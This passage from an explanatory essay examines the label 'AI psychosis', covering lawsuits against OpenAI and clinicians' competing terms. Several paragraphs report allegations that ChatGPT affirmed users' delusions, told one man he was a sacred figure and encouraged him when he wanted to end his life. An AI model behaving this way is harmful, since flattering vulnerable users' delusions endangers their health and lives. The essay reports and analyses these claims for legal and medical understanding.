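The lawyers' label fits their own account poorly. They write that Irwin had hardly slept, sent ChatGPT 1,460 messages in 48 hours, seemed manic to the crisis team and talked to people who did not exist. They also quote hospital records that mention "grandiose hallucinations". Those symptoms go well beyond delusional disorder. The psychiatrist's diagnosis of brief psychotic disorder may not have lasted, because it applies to episodes of less than a month, and Irwin was in and out of hospital from late May to late August 2025.

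The case won't depend on which of these names is used. In California, where he is suing, a plaintiff generally has to show that a product was a substantial factor in the harm, though not necessarily the only one. People can also claim if a product worsened an illness they already had. A lawyer therefore doesn't have to prove that a chatbot "induced" psychosis in a healthy person, which no published case has proved.

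Even so, a case is easier to present when the plaintiff has no psychiatric history. Irwin's lawyers write that he had no earlier psychiatric incidents. Tech Justice Law Project alleges in its amended complaint for Allan Brooks, a Canadian entrepreneur, that ChatGPT was "inducing him to experience delusions" and that he had no previous mental illness. OpenAI can look for evidence against such statements. Irwin's own complaint quotes a summary of his life that ChatGPT had saved, which mentions "deep depression" after a breakup. OpenAI could argue from this that he was already vulnerable, while his lawyers argue that ChatGPT exploited that vulnerability.

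Michael Lines, a 34-year-old Californian, already had bipolar disorder. He alleges that ChatGPT intensified his symptoms, confirmed his belief that he was a sacred figure and encouraged him when he wanted to end his life. The headlines use verbs that fit this claim, "fueled" in Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* and "worsened" in Dunya News' *California man sues OpenAI, says ChatGPT worsened his mental illness* (2026). His diagnosis makes it harder to blame ChatGPT for the illness, but it may also help his case, because he says he repeatedly told the chatbot about his bipolar medication and his lawyers can argue that the danger was therefore foreseeable. OpenAI responded that it trains its models to direct people with thoughts of self-harm towards real-world help.

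In October 2026, Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits. It says two of the plaintiffs, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, suffered "AI-induced psychosis". The third suit concerns a 15-year-old boy who died by suicide, and the organization doesn't say in its announcement that he was psychotic. The lawyers expect all three suits to join a coordinated proceeding in San Francisco called *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. That proceeding could therefore include both people who allege a new illness and people who allege no psychosis, and using a single phrase such as "AI psychosis" for all of them would make it less clear what each has to prove.

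Doctors' wording can also become evidence in court. Irwin's lawyers quote the phrase "likely driven by AI," which is an opinion about cause. A psychiatrist who writes "AI-induced" as shorthand may later have to defend it under oath. "Associated" is safer for a doctor who doesn't know the cause, but it is less useful to a patient whose chat log shows that the chatbot did harm.

### The people affected

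Some people accept the word "psychosis" for what happened to them. Shah and Morrin's patient called his episode a "drug, music, AI, spiritual psychosis". The phrase treats AI as one of several possible causes, and it lists more of them than any of the clinicians' terms. After he recovered, he wrote that psychosis was overwhelming and disorienting, and that technology "amplified that vulnerability". He had also put the same prompt into a different language model and got the suggestion that he see a doctor.

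Others prefer "spiral". Morrin and colleagues note that the press and online communities use it both for delusional crises and for milder changes in belief that never become an illness. They add that the word is increasingly part of the identity of communities that call themselves non-clinical. For someone who spent a month convinced of a grand theory and then lost interest, "spiral" describes the experience well, and "psychosis" may be both wrong and hurtful. Some people value what they went through, and Morrin and colleagues accept that such experiences can bring renewed curiosity.

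The word's breadth is also a danger. A man who is manic and hasn't slept for four days could take comfort in a group whose members say they are spiralling, not ill. "Psychosis" at least suggests that treatment exists. Spencer Roux, who worked with Torous on the four roles, told the Harvard Gazette that "you have to have hope that people in treatment can get better". He wants families and friends to look for the underlying causes and offer structured support.

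The strongest argument for "AI psychosis" is that people know the term. A mother whose son has started taking orders from ChatGPT is far more likely to search for it than for "AI-associated delusions". The National Academy of Medicine used the phrase in the title of its public interview with Ragy Girgis, then explained near the top that it is not a clinical diagnosis and that it covers both new delusions and the deepening of old ones. People who search for the popular term therefore see the correction straight away, but they might never find a page that used only the specialists' term.

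In Robert Hart's September 2025 *Wired* article, however, the psychiatrist Nina Vasan warned against naming a condition too soon. Torous makes the related point in the *Harvard Gazette* that nobody can begin to understand what is happening "until we know what the term really means". Once a condition has a name, doctors may stop looking for underlying mania or drug use, and researchers may count cases of something they have not yet defined.

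The warning applies most to terms that sound like diagnoses. Hudon and Stip, Tong and colleagues, and Olisaeloka and colleagues all deny that they are describing an established illness. The warning applies more to "AI delusional disorder", because "disorder" implies that psychiatrists have agreed on criteria, and Irwin's lawyers have already used a version of the term in a court filing.

Waiting to settle on a name has a drawback too. In 2025 doctors had no agreed name for these cases, so relatives looking for help had to rely on whatever phrase they found online. That phrase, "AI psychosis", is now too common for psychiatrists to withdraw, but it encourages the mistake that Vasan warned about. In June 2026, Augustin and colleagues published their "amplification spiral" as a hypothesis. Dupré's headline on Futurism, *New Paper Proposes What Really Causes AI Psychosis* (2026), implied that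 doctors had already identified a single condition and only its cause was missing.
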